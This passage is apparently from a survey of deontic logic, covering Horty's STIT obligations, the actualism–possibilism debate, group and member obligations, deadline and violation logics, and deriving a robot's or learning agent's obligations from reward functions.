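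The verdict changes with the smaller field {m1}. Accepting admits both p1, worth 10, and p2, worth 0, while declining admits only p3, worth 5. Neither option dominates the other, so the professor has no duty to accept and none to decline. He is in the position of Horty's gambler, except that the uncertain event is his own later choice.

Neither field yields the actualist verdict unless we add the prediction that the professor will not write. Only p2 and p3 then remain, and he ought to decline. Horty's conditional ought can express this, so his framework can represent both of the possibilists' duties, an unconditional one to accept and a conditional one to decline. But it does not settle the dispute between actualists and possibilists over whether the professor may treat his own failure as a given.

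The tree also doesn't contain the fact that actualists rely on, which is whether the professor would write if he accepted. It shows only that he may or may not. *Probabilism* proposes a solution to the debate for people who think freedom requires an open future of this kind. If all we have is a probability q that the professor would write, accepting has an expected value of 10q, which is better than declining only when q is above one half.

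Horty recognised that it is difficult to define what it is to *follow* a strategy. Suppose that in one history the professor accepts but the publisher loses the book in the post, so he never reaches m2. Both "accept, then write if the book arrives" and "accept, then do not write" admit that history. A moment and a history therefore determine the professor's present choice but not which strategy he is following. Horty's solution was a single operator meaning "the agent has a strategy that guarantees φ", with no separate operator for carrying the strategy out. Broersen and colleagues have since proposed evaluating formulas at a strategy as well as a state. The difference between having a strategy and carrying it out matters for the professor, because he has an excellent strategy but will not carry it out.

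Horty also ranks strategies only for an agent acting alone. When others act too, their later choices may depend on what the agent did earlier, so it is unclear what to hold fixed when comparing two plans. Each further step in a plan also makes dominance harder to achieve. McNamara, reviewing *Agency and Deontic Logic*, imagines having to drive to an appointment through many junctions, at any of which another driver could run a red light and kill him. Driving there does not dominate staying at home, so the obligation to keep the appointment disappears.

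*Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) adapts Horty's strategic ought to machines. An agent ought to ensure φ if all its optimal strategies ensure φ. This definition is possibilist because it assumes that the agent will follow its optimal policy for all time. It gives the wrong first step for a machine that will later depart from that policy. A designer who expects such lapses should compare first steps by what the machine will actually do after each one.

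### What can the agent make sure of now?

Goldman revised her view in 1978 because of a case in which both acts happen at once. Jones is driving through a tunnel behind a slow truck. The best thing for her to do is stay in her lane without accelerating. Changing lanes is illegal and would disrupt traffic, though it would disrupt it less if she accelerated. She is about to change lanes without accelerating. Given that she will change lanes, it seems she ought to accelerate. Given that she will not accelerate, it seems she ought to stay in her lane. But if she accelerated and stayed in her lane, she would hit the truck.

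Goldman concluded that one should compare complete combinations of acts, without holding fixed anything the agent is freely doing at the same moment. STIT already does this, because each choice at a moment represents everything the agent does then.

Goldman asked whether the agent would perform a later act if the agent now wanted to. Douglas Portmore developed this idea in 2011 and called his view *securitism*. An act is permissible if it is part of one of the best courses of action the agent can now secure, roughly by forming an intention that the agent would carry out. The intention and the attitudes behind it must be permissible too, so a course does not count if the agent could secure it only by adopting an irrational belief.

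Securitism distinguishes two versions of the professor's case. In the first, no intention he could form today would lead him to write the review. In the second, he would accept while secretly planning not to write it, but if he sincerely decided today to accept and write it, he would follow through.

| View | No present intention would get the review written | A sincere decision today would |
|---|---|---|
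| possibilism | accept | accept |
| simple actualism | decline | decline |
| securitism | decline | accept |

The securitist verdicts seem right about how the professor should reply to the invitation. In the first version, he has to plan around his later self much as he would around an unreliable colleague. In the second, he has no excuse, since he only has to make up his mind. But a STIT model cannot express this difference, because it does not represent intentions.

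Critics reply that securitism still lets a person's bad character cancel his duties. If nothing the murderer intends today would restrain him tomorrow, securitism implies that he ought to kill one person now. Securitists can answer that what he cannot now control should count as part of his circumstances. But tomorrow's killings will be his own free acts, unlike killings committed by a colleague.

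Jacob Ross raised a different problem for Portmore's securitism. Sally is a good person whom kidnappers will corrupt through no fault of hers. The most she can do today is ensure that in five years she kills one person rather than two, though when the time comes she will be able to refrain from killing anyone. Securitism permits the one killing as of today but forbids it when the day arrives. Ross therefore requires an agent to do the best it can *at every time*, holding fixed only what is not up to the agent at that time. Sally then has a duty all along not to kill. Defenders of securitism object that this concedes too much to possibilism, because she can do nothing today to ensure that she fulfils that duty.

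It may be a mistake to use one duty both to determine the agent's first step and to count its later failure as a violation. *Moral Obligations* (Timmerman and Cohen, 2016) defends hybrid theories with two moral "oughts", which aim to keep the advantages of actualism and possibilism. Michael McKinsey's earlier theory, from 1979, ranks obligations. An agent has a primary duty to follow the best course available. If the agent will not do so, it also has a secondary duty to follow the second best, and so on down to the course just above the one it will in fact take. If the professor is going to accept and not write, he violates a primary duty to accept and write and a secondary duty to decline. If he declines, he violates only the primary duty. This ranking explains why declining is the better decision for someone who will not write, without treating his unwillingness as an excuse.

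## When does a group's obligation bind its members?

Members of a group have to plan around each other's choices, much as Professor Procrastinate has to plan around a later self whose choices he may not control. In the delivery example, the robot and the nurse can together ensure that the patient gets the medicine, but neither can do so alone. Horty therefore defined the dominance ought for both groups and single agents, and later authors have used it to work out what a group's duty requires of each member.

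### The dominance ought for groups

A joint choice of a group G is the intersection of one choice from each member. The background states are the combinations of choices by agents outside G. Dominance and optimality otherwise work as they do for a single agent. When G has finitely many joint choices, ⊙[G]φ ("G ought to see to it that φ") is true if every optimal one guarantees φ.

In the delivery example, the robot and the nurse are the only agents, so there is only one background state for the group. Each of their four joint choices contains one history, and the histories have values 10, 0, 4 and 4. Only the first choice is optimal, so the robot and the nurse together ought to see to it that the medicine is delivered and that the robot fetches it. But the robot alone has no duty to fetch it, because staying is better if the nurse does not hold the door.

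Here, the robot ought to fetch if it can trust the nurse to hold the door. In other cases, agents have no guidance even if they trust each other to do their individual duties.

### Two buttons

Allan Gibbard described such a case in 1965, and Donald Regan made it central to *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980). In Regan's version, Whiff and Poof each have a button and choose independently whether to push it.

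| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff does not push | 0 | 6 |

Suppose neither pushes. Whiff gets 6 and would have got 0 by pushing, so Whiff has done the best thing possible given what Poof does. The same is true of Poof. But they could have had 10 if both had pushed.

The dominance ought gives this result:

1. If Poof pushes, Whiff does better by pushing (10 against 0). If Poof does not, Whiff does better by not pushing (6 against 0). Neither choice dominates the other, so both are optimal.
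2. ⊙[Whiff]φ is therefore true only if φ holds on all four histories, which means that φ is already settled. The same goes for Poof.
3. Whatever the two of them do, they fulfil all their individual duties.
4. For the pair, only "both push" is optimal, so the pair ought to see to it that both push.
5. If either fails to push, the pair violates its duty and neither member violates any.

The third step is unsurprising, since dominance requires so little of Whiff and Poof. The outcome worth 6 is more troubling because it also satisfies the stricter rule that each should do the best they can given what the other does.

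Regan concluded that each agent should join with whoever else is willing to cooperate and help produce the best possible result given what everyone else does. *Cooperation, ‘Ought Morally’, and Principles of Moral Harmony* argues that views that require such cooperation have their own problems, and that these examples give no reason to abandon the theory that each agent ought to do the best they can. This seems right if the question is whether Whiff did anything wrong. But someone advising both agents needs a reason to recommend the outcome worth 10 over the one worth 6, and the agents' individual duties do not provide one.

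### Groups within groups

In *The irreducibility of collective obligations*, Tamminga and Hindriks (2019) prove several theorems about how a group's duties relate to those of its members. Their models cover a single moment and assign each combination of everyone's actions the value 1 (ideal) or 0 (not ideal).

A group's duty does not imply the same duty for a member, as the button example shows. This is easy to miss in English, because "Whiff and Poof ought to see to it" looks like two claims joined by "and", but in the formula the pair is a single agent.

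A member's duty also does not imply the same duty for the group. Suppose someone is drowning, and Angela can save them by swimming out, or Bob can save them by taking a boat. Angela ought to swim, because swimming is better than staying ashore if Bob does not take the boat and at least as good if he does. The pair has no duty to see to it that she swims, because it is just as good if Bob goes alone.

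However, a group and a part of it can never have *contradictory* duties. If a subgroup's part in an optimal group choice is not optimal for the subgroup, we can replace that part with an optimal one that dominates it. The new joint choice is at least as good in every background state, so it is still optimal for the group. If the group had a duty to ensure φ and the subgroup had a duty to ensure ¬φ, this joint choice would have to guarantee both, which is impossible.

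Two groups with no members in common cannot have contradictory duties either, because independence allows both to fulfil their duties at once. But groups that share a member can have contradictory duties. In another of Tamminga and Hindriks's rescues, Angela and Bob can save the swimmer by both swimming out. Bob and Charlotte can do so in a dinghy that only Charlotte can operate, provided Bob does not swim out first. Swimming works for Angela and Bob whatever Charlotte does, while their other options fail or depend on her, so they ought to see to it that Bob swims. For the same reason, Bob and Charlotte ought to see to it that he does not, so he cannot help both pairs fulfil their duties.

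The three together have no duty to choose one rescue over the other, because both are optimal for them. The conflict comes from treating each pair as if nothing were known about the third person, and it disappears if all three plan together. But a robot assigned to two teams may be in Bob's position, and its designer then has to decide which team takes priority or plan for both teams at once.

Barteld Kooi and Allard Tamminga studied such conflicts in *Moral conflicts between groups of agents* (2008), for one or two groups and one or two moral codes. Their formulas specify in whose interest a group ought to act. A single group never has contradictory duties under one code, but it may under two. Suppose two prisoners get one year each if both stay silent and five each if both confess, while a prisoner who confesses alone goes free and the other gets ten. The first prisoner ought to confess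 if only that prisoner's years count, but ought to stay silent if the total counts, since silence gives a total of 2 years instead of 10 if the other stays silent, and the total is 10 either way if the other confesses. Tamminga and Hindriks exclude such cases by assuming one code, so their consistency theorems do not cover a team whose members have different goals.

### Do individual duties add up to the group's duty?

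Individualists hold that statements about what a group ought to do are equivalent to statements about what its members ought to do. Tamminga and Hindriks reject this, even though they assume that a group is just a set of individuals and a group action just a combination of individual actions. Their theorems rule out the simplest translation, in which each member has the group's duty, but a more complicated translation might still exist.

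The button example shows that a group's duty cannot always be expressed in a language that describes only individual duties and what agents or groups see to. If the 10 and the 6 in the table are swapped, Whiff's options still compare the same way for each fixed choice by Poof, since both numbers are more than 0. All individual duties therefore stay the same, including conditional ones such as "push if Poof pushes". What anyone sees to also stays the same, because it does not depend on the values. But the pair now ought to see to it that *neither* pushes. Every statement in the language keeps its truth value after the swap, so none can be equivalent to "the pair ought to see to it that both push", which becomes false.

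An individualist might settle for a translation that works under suitable background conditions. Van De Putte, Duijf and Tamminga study this weaker relation in *Conditional Expressivity and Collective Deontic Admissibility*. Their basic result is again negative, since no consistent conditions about single agents make "the group performs an optimal joint choice" equivalent to a statement about single agents. The proof replaces each action with two copies, like doing it with the left hand or the right. If a combination counts as not ideal whenever members of the group use different hands, every statement about single agents keeps its truth value, but a joint choice that used to be optimal no longer is when the hands differ. If all such combinations count as ideal instead, a joint choice that was not optimal becomes optimal when the hands differ.

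These results depend on excluding the impersonal O from the individualist's language, although individualists may use it because it does not ascribe a duty to anybody. If a group contains every agent and each joint choice leaves only one history, ⊙[G]φ is equivalent to Oφ, because both formulas require φ on all the best histories. An individualist can then say that it *ought to be* that both agents push. This translation fails for smaller groups. In the rescue with three people, Bob swims on some of the best histories but not on others, so "it ought to be that Bob swims" is false, although he and Angela together ought to see to it that he swims.

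### Dividing the duty by means of a plan

If a group's duty does not give its members individual duties, they need another basis for deciding what to do. Tamminga and Hindriks propose a group plan, a set of one or more of the group's optimal joint choices that the members have adopted. Each member has a *member obligation* to do their part in one of the joint choices in the plan.

Some plans can fail even when each member does their part. Suppose Angela and Bob will save a swimmer if both swim or both take the dinghy, and otherwise the swimmer drowns. If their plan is "both swim or both take the dinghy", Angela may swim while Bob takes the dinghy. Each has then done their part in one of the permitted joint choices, but the swimmer drowns. The plan "both swim" avoids this.

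The general condition is that the plan must be *closed*, meaning that if members take their parts from different joint choices in the plan, the resulting combination is also in the plan. Since a plan contains only optimal joint choices, a group whose plan is closed fulfils its duty whenever all its members fulfil their member obligations. A group can also fulfil its duty when its members do not fulfil their member obligations. If the plan is "both swim" and both take the dinghy instead, they save the swimmer although neither does what the plan requires.

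Member obligations can also conflict with individual ones. In the case where either Angela or Bob can save the swimmer alone, they might agree that Bob will take the boat and Angela will stay ashore. Angela then has a member obligation not to swim and an individual obligation to swim. Her individual obligation protects the swimmer if Bob fails, and the plan gives up that protection. The model provides no reason to give it up, because sending both is also optimal. Any reason to keep Angela ashore, such as the risk to her, would have to be included in the values.

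In the delivery example, the only optimal joint choice is for the robot to fetch and the nurse to hold the door, so the only possible plan gives the robot a member obligation to fetch. The robot keeps this obligation even if it sees the nurse walk away, which would make staying the better choice. Tamminga and Hindriks assume that members act fully believing that everyone will follow the plan, and they allow that individual duties may outweigh member obligations. A designer should also specify when evidence of another member's failure cancels the robot's obligation.

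In *Collective obligations, group plans and individual actions*, Tamminga and Duijf study how publicly adopting a plan changes the situation in which each member decides. In the button case, adopting "both push" gives Whiff a reason to disregard the possibility that Poof will not push. Pushing is then Whiff's only optimal choice.

The theory gives no rule for how a group should choose among several good plans. If two nurses are available and one is enough to hold the door, the group's duty does not determine which of them must interrupt other work. Schulz argues in *So What's My Part?* that working out individual duties from a collective one also raises questions of distributive justice. Dominance can address these questions only if the values of histories take account of fairness.

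### Can a mere collection of people have a duty?

The formula ⊙[G]φ is meaningful for any set of agents, even strangers. Many philosophers think this lets too many groups have obligations. Stephanie Collins argues in *Group Duties* (2019) that a group can bear a duty only if it has a procedure for making decisions as a group. A state or a company has one, and so do friends on a snowboarding trip who talk until they agree on a route. People who merely share a goal have no such procedure, even if they all know they share it.

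Virginia Held's example of five subway passengers who watch someone being strangled tests this requirement. The passengers have no procedure for making decisions as a group, so on Collins's view the group has no duty to intervene. Held thinks the passengers may still be responsible, as a group, for failing to decide what to do. An individualist can agree that something went wrong and say that each passenger ought to have called on the others to help. This is plausible for people in the same carriage, who can talk to each other. Other writers require less than Collins does, only that each member be able to consider the situation from the group's point of view.

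The logic cannot settle this dispute, because an individualist can accept every theorem about ⊙[G] and still read the formula as stating which joint choices are best, not as assigning a duty to the group. The irreducibility results show that facts about the best joint choices cannot be derived from the members' duties, but they do not establish that a group can be blamed.

The dispute matters most when things go badly and no single person seems responsible. Tamminga and Hindriks assume that people are to blame only if they have violated an obligation. If so, neither Whiff nor Poof is individually to blame for ending up with 6. If a group had a closed plan and still failed, at least one member must have departed from it. If the plan was not closed, everyone may have done their part, and any fault lies in the earlier decision to adopt it. One proposed remedy is to give certain people a heightened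 responsibility for what the group does, which helps when somebody could have organised the others beforehand. When nobody could, as with two isolated people who guess wrong, it seems better to accept that nobody is to blame and change the arrangement that left them guessing.

A group can bring something about even if some of its members contribute nothing. If a visitor is standing in the corridor when the robot and nurse deliver the medicine, the formula [G]"delivered" is also true when G is all three of them. Belnap and Perloff distinguish plain joint agency from *strict* joint agency, in which every participant is essential. The robot and nurse strictly see to the delivery, but the group of three does not, because the visitor is not essential.

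Strictness alone is a poor test of who contributed. If two nurses hold the door and either would have been enough, neither is essential to the group of three. But each nurse belongs, with the robot, to a smaller group that strictly sees to the delivery. The visitor belongs to no such group, which is a better reason for leaving the visitor out. None of these tests refers to intentions or requires the agents to know about each other. The tests can identify who helped to cause a harm, but blame requires further evidence about what each agent knew and could have avoided.

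### The computational cost of groups

Adding groups makes automated reasoning much harder. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen report that their logic of beliefs and expected utility, which has operators only for single agents, is decidable. In 2008 Andreas Herzig and François Schwarzentruber proved that STIT logic with operators for all groups is undecidable when there are three or more agents, even without obligations. As with individual obligations, adding the group ought cannot make the problem easier.

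This does not prevent a designer from checking a particular finite model, because an algorithm can compare all the joint choices, but their number makes this difficult. Ten robots with five choices each have 9,765,625 joint choices, and they form 1,023 different groups whose duties the designer might want to know. Checking only the teams that have to work together greatly reduces the number of groups, but not the number of joint choices for all ten robots.

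## How are deadlines and lasting duties expressed?

Most of the duties discussed so far concern a single choice, but many practical duties extend over time. Logicians distinguish them by when they require something:

- A *punctual* obligation requires something at the very step that triggers it. When the fire alarm sounds, the hospital robot must stop.
- An *achievement* obligation requires something at least once before a deadline. The robot must deliver the medicine before noon.
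- A *maintenance* obligation requires something at every step until a deadline. The robot must keep its trolley locked until noon.

A deadline can be any condition, not just a clock time. "I must finish work before dinner" sets a deadline even if nobody knows when dinner will be.

### A violation when the deadline arrives

*Designing a Deontic Logic of Deadlines* (Broersen, Dignum and colleagues, 2004) defines achievement obligations in a branching-time temporal logic with a violation constant V. An agent ought to achieve φ before the deadline δ if, on every history, V is true whenever δ arrives and φ has not yet been true.

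This suits a case like Yara's, who has made two promises that both fall due at noon. Her two duties do not imply that she must do both at the same instant, because V depends only on whether each is done in time. If she cannot do both, V will be true at noon on every history, so a violation is unavoidable. The dominance ought leads to a contradiction in her case, but this approach does so only if one adds an axiom that agents can always avoid violations.

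The definition also produces some empty duties. If φ is certain to happen before δ, the condition holds trivially, so everybody has, for example, a duty that the sun rise before noon. Requiring that φ might not happen before δ removes such cases, just as requiring that φ might fail does for the deliberative ought.

### What remains after the deadline?

A customer who misses the date for paying a bill still owes the money, but nobody wants a wedding cake the day after the wedding. Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues (2007), in *Characterising Deadlines in Temporal Modal Defeasible Logic*, object that earlier deadline logics do not distinguish these cases. They write each duty as a group of rules in a defeasible logic, where a rule can give way to a stronger rule with the opposite conclusion. An invoice payable within 30 days has these rules:

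1. From the day the invoice arrives, the customer ought to pay, with no end date.
2. If the customer pays while this duty is in force, it ends the next day.
3. If the duty is still in force on day 31, there is a violation.

A customer who gets the invoice on day 0 and pays on day 20 has no duty from day 21, so commits no violation on day 31. A customer who has not paid by then commits a violation and still has to pay. A further rule can add a fine. For the wedding cake, the first rule ends the duty on the day of the wedding.

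As printed, the second rule mistakenly cancels the duty only for the day after the payment, so by the logic's proof conditions the duty would return on day 22. The rule's conclusion needs to cover all later days.

Governatori and colleagues classify deadlines by four features: obligation or permission, achievement or maintenance, whether there is an explicit sanction, and whether the norm still applies after the deadline. They think nine of the 16 combinations make sense.

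| Norm | Sanction | Survives the deadline | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| achievement obligation | yes | yes | pay within 30 days, or pay a fine as well |
| achievement obligation | yes | no | deliver the wedding cake in time, or lose the payment |
| achievement obligation | no | yes | pay within 30 days, with no fine |
| achievement obligation | no | no | arrive before dinner |
| maintenance obligation | yes | no | keep a positive balance for 30 days, or the bank blocks the account |
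| maintenance obligation | no | no | the same, without the block |
| achievement permission | no | no | return a product within 30 days |
| maintenance permission | yes | no | have a negative balance for up to 30 days, then pay 10% interest |
| maintenance permission | no | no | the same, without the interest |

They exclude sanctions for failing to use a right, such as the right to return a product. They also hold that permissions and maintenance obligations by definition end at their deadlines, so if someone breaks a ten-day quarantine and has to stay an extra day, that day must count as a sanction, not a continuation of the original duty. Some deadlines involve no norm at all. A traveller who wants to get to Rome has to catch the last train at 22:05, but violates no norm by missing it.

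### How an unmet duty carries over

In the invoice rules, the duty lasts because somebody wrote it without an end date. In *What I Fail to Do Today, I Have to Do Tomorrow*, Broersen and Brunel (2008) look for a semantics in which unmet duties persist by themselves. They call this the propagation property, which can be written with the impersonal O as (OFφ ∧ ¬φ) → XOFφ. This means that if φ ought to be true now or later and is not true now, then at the next step it still ought to be true, either at that step or later.

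The starting point is a product of temporal and deontic logic, in which each history has a fixed set of ideal histories. In such a product, a duty can disappear before it is fulfilled. Suppose a borrower ought to return a library book on Monday or Tuesday. The book goes back on Monday in one ideal history and on Tuesday in another. The actual borrower does nothing on Monday. On Tuesday, the first ideal history contains no further return, because the book is already back. The book therefore no longer goes back "now or later" in all ideal histories, so the duty has disappeared although the borrower still has the book.

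Broersen and Brunel solve this by counting only the ideal histories that share the actual past. On Tuesday, the history with the Monday return no longer counts, and the duty remains. Duties then persist as long as the agent violates no duty about the present moment. If the borrower does nothing on Tuesday either, no ideal history shares the actual past, and the borrower's duties depend on a lower level of ideality.

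This lower level can explain why some duties remain after their deadlines pass. If returning the book late is better than keeping it, the best remaining histories contain a late return, so the borrower still ought to return it. A late wedding cake improves nothing, so the baker has no duty to deliver one. Horty's ranking likewise gives the man who missed his plane a duty to call his aunt, and a model with only two levels would lose this duty too.

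### Checking a recorded run

A robot's log records a single run, so checking it for violations does not require a tree of possible futures. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025) expresses duties as violation specifications, temporal-logic formulas that become true when the agent breaks a norm. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, by Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, uses the same formulas. Here β is the trigger, α is what the duty requires and δ is the deadline.

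| Duty | Violation specification | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| punctual | F(β ∧ ¬α) | at some step, β is true and α is not |
| achievement | F(β ∧ (¬α U δ)) | after some β, δ arrives before α has been true |
| maintenance | F(β ∧ (¬δ U ¬α)) | after some β, α fails before δ has passed |

Suppose an order for medicine obliges the robot to deliver it before noon and to keep the trolley locked until noon. The robot's log contains this trace:

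| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| order arrives | yes | no | no | no | no |
| noon | no | no | no | yes | no |
| medicine delivered | no | no | no | yes | no |
| trolley locked | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |

For the delivery, the formula to check at step 1 is ¬"delivered" U "noon". Noon comes at step 4, and there is no delivery at steps 1, 2 or 3, so the formula is true and the robot has violated its duty. The delivery at step 4 does not change this, because "until" requires ¬"delivered" only at the steps before "noon". If the robot had delivered at step 3, there would have been no violation.

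For the trolley, the formula is ¬"noon" U ¬"locked". The trolley is unlocked at step 4, and none of the earlier steps is noon, so the formula is true and the robot has violated this duty too. If the robot had unlocked the trolley only at step 5, noon would already have passed and the formula would be false.

Achieving something at the deadline step is therefore too late, but a duty to maintain something still applies at that step. The general rules of Governatori and colleagues have the same effect. Under these rules, a duty to achieve something ends only at the step after it is achieved, so it is still in force at the deadline if the agent achieves it then. A maintenance duty also covers the deadline. To count a delivery at noon as punctual, one can use ¬α U (δ ∧ ¬α) instead. To end the maintenance duty just before noon, one can use ¬δ U (¬α ∧ ¬δ).

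The specifications have some other consequences that are easy to miss:

- If the run ends before δ, there is no violation of the achievement duty. A robot that shuts down for good at 11:59 has violated nothing.
- If the order arrives exactly at noon, the robot violates the achievement duty at once, even if it delivers immediately. Changing the formula to F(β ∧ ¬α ∧ X(¬α U δ)) gives it until the next noon.
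- If two orders arrive before noon, one delivery satisfies both, because α does not specify which order it fulfils. The hospital-data system of Akaichi, Flouris and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Managing Temporal Obligations in GUCON Using SPARQL-star and RDF-star*, avoids this by creating a separate obligation for each matching doctor, patient and report.
- Once true for a run, the formula stays true, so it cannot distinguish one violation from several. Neufeld and colleagues therefore reset the check after each violation when they train agents, and count every further step at which a maintenance duty fails as a new violation.

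### Can linear temporal logic represent norms?

Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, argues that linear temporal logic (LTL) may be unsuitable for norms. His example is a fictional privacy act, based on Australian principles, with three provisions:

1. Collecting personal information (A) is forbidden without a court order (C).
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it (B) is a defence.
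3. Collecting medical information (D) is forbidden unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information.

An agency with no court order collects personal and medical information at step 1 and destroys the personal information at step 2. The destruction excuses the collection of the personal information. But the agency never had *permission* to collect the personal information, so collecting the medical information was illegal. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges, and all agreed.

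To write the act in LTL, Governatori represents a prohibition on A as G¬A. If a permission is the absence of a prohibition, "A is permitted" becomes ¬G¬A, which is equivalent to FA. The third provision then yields two formulas, G¬A → G¬D and FA → FD. Both are true of the agency's run, the first because A happens, which makes G¬A false, and the second because D also happens. The formulas for the other provisions are also true, so the run counts as compliant even though the agency has broken the law.

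Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the fault lies in this translation, since "permitted" does not mean "will eventually happen". Instead of translating the provisions, they classify the runs. Slightly simplified, their formulas are:

- fully compliant: G(C ∨ (¬A ∧ ¬D))
- weakly compliant: F(¬C ∧ A) ∧ G((¬C ∧ A) → FB) ∧ G(¬C → ¬D)
- violating: F(¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬FB)))

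Every run satisfies exactly one of these formulas. The agency's run is violating, because D happens without C. Alechina and colleagues add that a real law would set a time limit for the destruction. Without one, nobody could prove from a finite log that an agency had failed to destroy the data, since the agency might still destroy it later. They also suggest replacing B with "not accessed until destroyed", because FB alone would excuse an agency that reads the data first.

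The reply shows that LTL can separate legal runs from illegal ones. Governatori had conceded this, but thought it useless because people must first work out which runs are legal. The formulas support his point. The act makes collecting medical information depend on a permission, but the formulas make it depend on the court order, so somebody had to work out that the two conditions are equivalent. If parliament later allowed agencies to collect personal information with the person's consent, the third provision could stay the same, but all three formulas would have to change.

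Another reply is to add a deontic operator. In the defeasible logic of Governatori and colleagues, "if collecting personal information is permitted, so is collecting medical information" can be a rule that overrides a general prohibition. Without a court order, the agency has no permission to collect personal information, so the rule does not apply and the prohibition stands. But an operator is not enough if its semantics treats excused violations as permitted. Governatori notes that standard deontic logic has the same paradox when "permitted" means "true in at least one legal state" and states with excused violations count as legal.

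Neufeld and colleagues accept that no LTL formula faithfully represents an obligation, and they use LTL only to express violations. This is enough for a monitor that has to recognise violations. But a system that must work out what it is permitted to do from the text of the rules, or adapt when one rule changes, needs to represent the norms themselves.

### Duties over time in STIT

Temporal deontic STIT logics combine an ought operator with operators for time and choice. In the value-free logic of van Berkel and Lyon, G and F mean "at all later moments" and "at some later moment", excluding the present, and H and P are their counterparts for earlier moments. The logic has no "next" or "until", but it can express a single deadline. For example, ⊙[robot]G("noon" → P"delivered") means that the robot ought to see to it that whenever noon comes, the medicine has already been delivered.

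Since ⊙[i]φ implies ◇[i]φ, the robot can have the duty this formula expresses only if one of its *present* choices guarantees the delivery whatever anyone does later, including the robot itself. If it must first fetch the medicine and then hand it over, no present choice guarantees the delivery, because the robot could still stop halfway. It then has no duty now to deliver by noon, just as Professor Procrastinate has no duty to accept when only his first choice counts. *Strategic Deontic Temporal Logic as a Reduction to ATL* (Broersen, 2006) extends the earlier deadline logic to ATL, where a strategy can provide the guarantee instead of a single choice.

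Rong and Ding express a lasting duty in another way, by putting the temporal operator outside the ought. Their histories consist of numbered steps, and their models satisfy nine conditions. Four are the usual STIT assumptions about individual choices, joint choices, independence and undivided histories. A fifth is that histories can share a moment only at the same step. The other four make an agent's permitted actions behave exactly like the ideal choices of van Berkel and Lyon. Agent a ought to see to φ, written Oₐ[a]φ, if all of a's permitted actions guarantee φ.

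Suppose a borrower must pay interest every year until repaying the loan. In the notation used here, Rong and Ding's formula is (Oₐ[a]"pays interest") U "repaid". By their axiom for "until", this is true if the loan is repaid now, or if the borrower ought to pay interest now and the formula is true again next year. Each year's duty requires only what the borrower can do that year. If the operators were swapped, giving Oₐ[a]("pays interest" U "repaid"), the borrower's present choice would have to guarantee all the later payments.

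Rong and Ding's "until" also implies that the loan will eventually be repaid. If the borrower never repays it, the formula is false, although the duty to pay interest should then last forever. Adding "or GOₐ[a]'pays interest'" to the formula fixes this by giving the weaker "until", which allows the second condition never to come true.

For a promise with no date, Rong and Ding suggest FOₐ[a]φ, which means that at some step agent a will have a duty to see to φ at that same step. This does not quite fit a promise that one may keep early. If a borrower promises to repay a debt someday and repays it tomorrow, the borrower should owe nothing more, but the formula is true only if a duty to pay arises at some step.

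These formulas describe how long a duty lasts but do not explain why it lasts. Rong and Ding acknowledge that their logic has no account of how norms persist. They suggest representing rights as tokens that agents keep by default and can transfer to one another. Broersen and Brunel's propagation property partly explains persistence, but Rong and Ding point out that it covers only a single agent.

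Their logic can also describe the *power* to change duties, a concept they take from the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld. Suppose b offers to sell a phone to a. By accepting, a can give both of them new duties:

◇[a]X(Oₐ[a]"a pays" ∧ O_b[b]"b hands over the phone")

The X is essential because, as with Queen Anne's order, the new duties can begin only at the next step. However, the formula describes what a can physically do, which is different from legal power. If a's phone line is down, a may still have the legal power to accept but be unable to use it. Rong and Ding therefore offer an alternative, □G([a]"accepts" → X"both have these duties"), which does not require a to be able to accept. But if a can never accept, this alternative is true whatever duties it names.

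Rong and Ding prove that their axioms are complete and that the logic is decidable. Any formula that is true in some model can be tested in a finite structure, but the number of states may be doubly exponential in the formula's length (2^(2^5) is already more than four billion). The test therefore needs at most doubly exponential *memory* (2-EXPSPACE). Rong and Ding call this bound very rough and expect doubly exponential *time* to be enough, as it is for a similar temporal STIT logic without duties.

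## Can an agent's obligations be derived from its reward function?

A Markov decision process contains both values and probabilities, so its choices can be ranked by expected value even when none dominates. *Generating Deontic Obligations From Utility-Maximizing Systems* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2022) uses this ranking to define a STIT logic for learning agents, called Expected Act Utilitarianism. In this logic, an agent ought to see to it that A holds exactly when every choice with the highest expected value guarantees A. The name refers only to the use of numerical values, and the logic does not assume utilitarianism or any other ethical theory.

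### From a decision process to a tree

The translation unrolls the decision process into a tree:

1. The start state becomes the first moment, and each later visit to a state becomes a new moment.
2. Each action available in a state becomes a choice, which contains all the histories that may follow the action.
3. The transition probabilities become probabilities of moving from one moment to the next.
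4. The value of a history is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less.

The expected value of a choice K at moment m is then

Q(K) = Σ Pr(m′ | m) · (R(m′) + γ · max Q(K′)).

The sum covers every next moment m′ that K may lead to. R(m′) is the reward for reaching m′, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and K′ ranges over the agent's choices at m′. Reinforcement learning algorithms use the same equation to define optimal actions, so an action is optimal in the decision process exactly when the corresponding choice is optimal in the tree. The *expected ought*, written ⊙ₑ[i]φ here, is true if φ holds on every history in every optimal choice.

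In a diagram by Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, an agent can wait or bet on a fair coin that pays 10 for heads and 5 for tails. If it waits, it can take a certain 7 or bet on a coin that pays 8 with probability 0.7 and 4 otherwise. The later bet averages 6.8, so an agent that waits should take the 7. Betting at once averages 7.5, so the agent ought to do that. It has no duty to get heads, because no choice guarantees it, but it ought to ensure that heads has a probability of at least 0.5. The logic can express this obligation because φ may be a formula such as P≥0.5("heads").

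In the delivery example, fetching is better on average if the probability p that the nurse holds the door is above 0.4, so the robot ought to fetch. It ought to stay if p is below 0.4. At exactly 0.4 both choices are optimal, and it has neither duty. If p is 0.5, the robot ought to ensure a probability of at least 0.5 that the medicine arrives, but it has no duty to ensure that the medicine arrives. The model no longer includes the nurse as an agent, so it cannot represent the nurse's duty to hold the door.

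Shea-Blymyer and Abbas print "ought implies can" without the symbol for possibility, as "if i ought to see to φ, then i sees to φ". This would mean that agents always do what they ought to do, but the proof establishes only that i can see to φ.

### Finding and checking the obligations in a reward

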